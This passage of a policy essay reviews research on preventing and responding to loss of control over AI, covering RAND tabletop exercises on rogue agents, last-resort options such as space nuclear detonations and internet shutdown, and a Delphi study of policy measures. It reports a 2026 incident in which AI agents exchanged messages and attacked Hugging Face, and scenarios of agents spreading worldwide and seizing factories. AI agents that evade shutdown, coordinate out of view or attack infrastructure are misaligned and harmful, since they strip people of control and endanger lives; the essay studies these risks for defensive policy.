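Open releases are harder to justify when the threat is extinction. A government that was ready to change course could stop the next release, but it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in effect that catastrophic misalignment is speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that seemed in early 2025 to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. But this uncertainty is a reason to avoid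 irreversible steps until research settles it. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that remain harmless if their assumptions turn out to be wrong, and by their own account open releases may not meet that standard.

Their claim that restrictions gain only a few months is also a weaker objection to a worldwide halt. The claim is about how fast others catch up with the best models, and if nobody were building better ones, followers could catch up only with models that already existed. Their doubts about enforcement are still serious, because a halt would have to hold for years while training got cheaper.

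Resilience is politically difficult because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that this is why governments have neglected it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats resilience as part of how a country competes in AI, which might persuade officials who care more about rivals than about extinction to invest in it.

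### Deciding when there is an emergency

If prevention fails, people have to detect the loss of control and respond to it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that governments and developers had no common framework for analysing a loss of control and did not agree on its best warning signs. Company safety frameworks had no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection depended mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking.

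An agreed threshold might have led OpenAI to stop its test before its agents attacked Hugging Face a year later, but only if the threshold had covered agents leaving one another messages, which looked minor at the time. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers set up and rehearse escalation procedures, and that governments consider making incident reports compulsory. They warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of a lot of resources before anyone detects it.

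RAND's exercises about rogue AI agents show how hard the next decisions could be. In the four runs that Smith and colleagues describe, participants played the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. They learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that similar attacks were happening around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible, and the best response depended on who it was.

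| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

A government could hardly prepare to confront China while asking for its help. A wrong guess about who was behind an attack could therefore waste the time in which cooperation might still work, or start a war without the AI system having to plan one. Participants wanted faster ways to trace an attack and looked for steps that would make sense whoever was behind it. These included isolating data centres that might be compromised, strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and planning how to disable dangerous robots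 and vehicles.

After a week of game time, participants learned that AI agents were responsible, had spread worldwide and had begun taking over factories. They wanted to shut down the riskiest machines but did not know which ones they were or whether the government could shut them down. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines. Participants also wanted to understand the agents' goals, since the agents did not communicate.

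The exercises are better evidence of what governments lack than of what AI can do, because RAND's designers decided how far the agents had spread. The groups were also small, and each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. Still, if people with this much experience did not know what they could switch off, officials in a real incident might well lose time finding out.

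### Last resorts against a rogue AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options the United States could use alone, at short notice, against a hostile AI system that had spread around the world.

The most destructive intervention is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, producing electromagnetic pulses that would damage electronics on the ground. Covering even a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses might take about 150 detonations, and buildings could shield much of the equipment inside them. The pulses could also cripple the power and communications that people would need to fight back against the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate.

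Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the system to spread and coordinate. But the internet has so many alternative connections that a complete shutdown would probably fail, and physically disconnecting its main exchange points would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Even a successful shutdown would leave copies of the system running and would disconnect hospitals, banks and emergency services.

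Vermeer considers AI tools more promising, though highly speculative. One kind would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue system needed. Another would search for copies of the system and delete them. This second tool might need as much independence as its target to keep up with it, and people might then lose control of it too. It would have an advantage in computing power, because its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue system would have to steal what it used.

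Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, so prevention matters most, and that countries should plan together before a crisis. Local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, might still work. He deliberately left them out, and they become more useful when countries have coordinated in advance. OpenAI ended the July 2026 incident by switching off its own agents. The best time to respond is while a system still runs on computers whose owners can turn it off, so a month's earlier warning may help more than any of the last resorts Vermeer considers.

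### What 24 experts thought would work

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 24 US-based experts judged 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds and could revise their views between rounds. The experts doubted that most of the measures were desirable or feasible, and by the final round they had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them.

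The experts rated incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards as most promising. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors as least promising. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues suggest that legal protection for researchers who look for dangerous flaws could help sooner.

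These ratings combine how well a measure would work with how likely anyone is to adopt it. A mandatory audit could rank low because the experts expected politicians to block it, even if it would work better than a voluntary standard once in force. RAND published the study in March 2026 but questioned the experts in January and February 2025, well before the attack on Hugging Face and the developers' pauses, so the experts' view of what is feasible may have changed. The study is a useful guide to what could start without new federal laws, but it provides little evidence about what would prevent extinction.

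### Measures that serve all three positions

Someone who estimates the risk in stages, as Carlsmith does, should value early warning and incident reporting, because they make people more likely to correct a small failure before it grows. Narayanan and Kapoor count both among their no-regret policies. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect little warning from a system strong enough to win, but better information about weaker systems could still strengthen the case for the halt they want. Disclosure also did well in the Delphi study, so it faces the fewest obstacles.

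Biological defences are also useful on all three views, though less equally. They matter most on RAND's view, because they protect against the weapon RAND found hardest to dismiss. In a stage-by-stage estimate, they make disempowerment or extinction less likely after other safeguards have failed. On Soares's view, they would barely slow a superintelligence, but in the meantime they would protect people from terrorists and weaker AI systems and save lives in natural epidemics. The same is true of human control over nuclear weapons and smaller arsenals, which would also reduce the danger of an ordinary war.

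The ability to shut down particular AI systems quickly has perhaps the widest appeal. RAND's participants wanted a way to turn off compromised machines, while Barnett and Scher want an Off Switch for advanced AI development. Both powers require governments to know where the important computers are, who runs them and whom to call. People with very different estimates of the probability of extinction could work together to gather this information, even though they would still disagree about when to order a shutdown.
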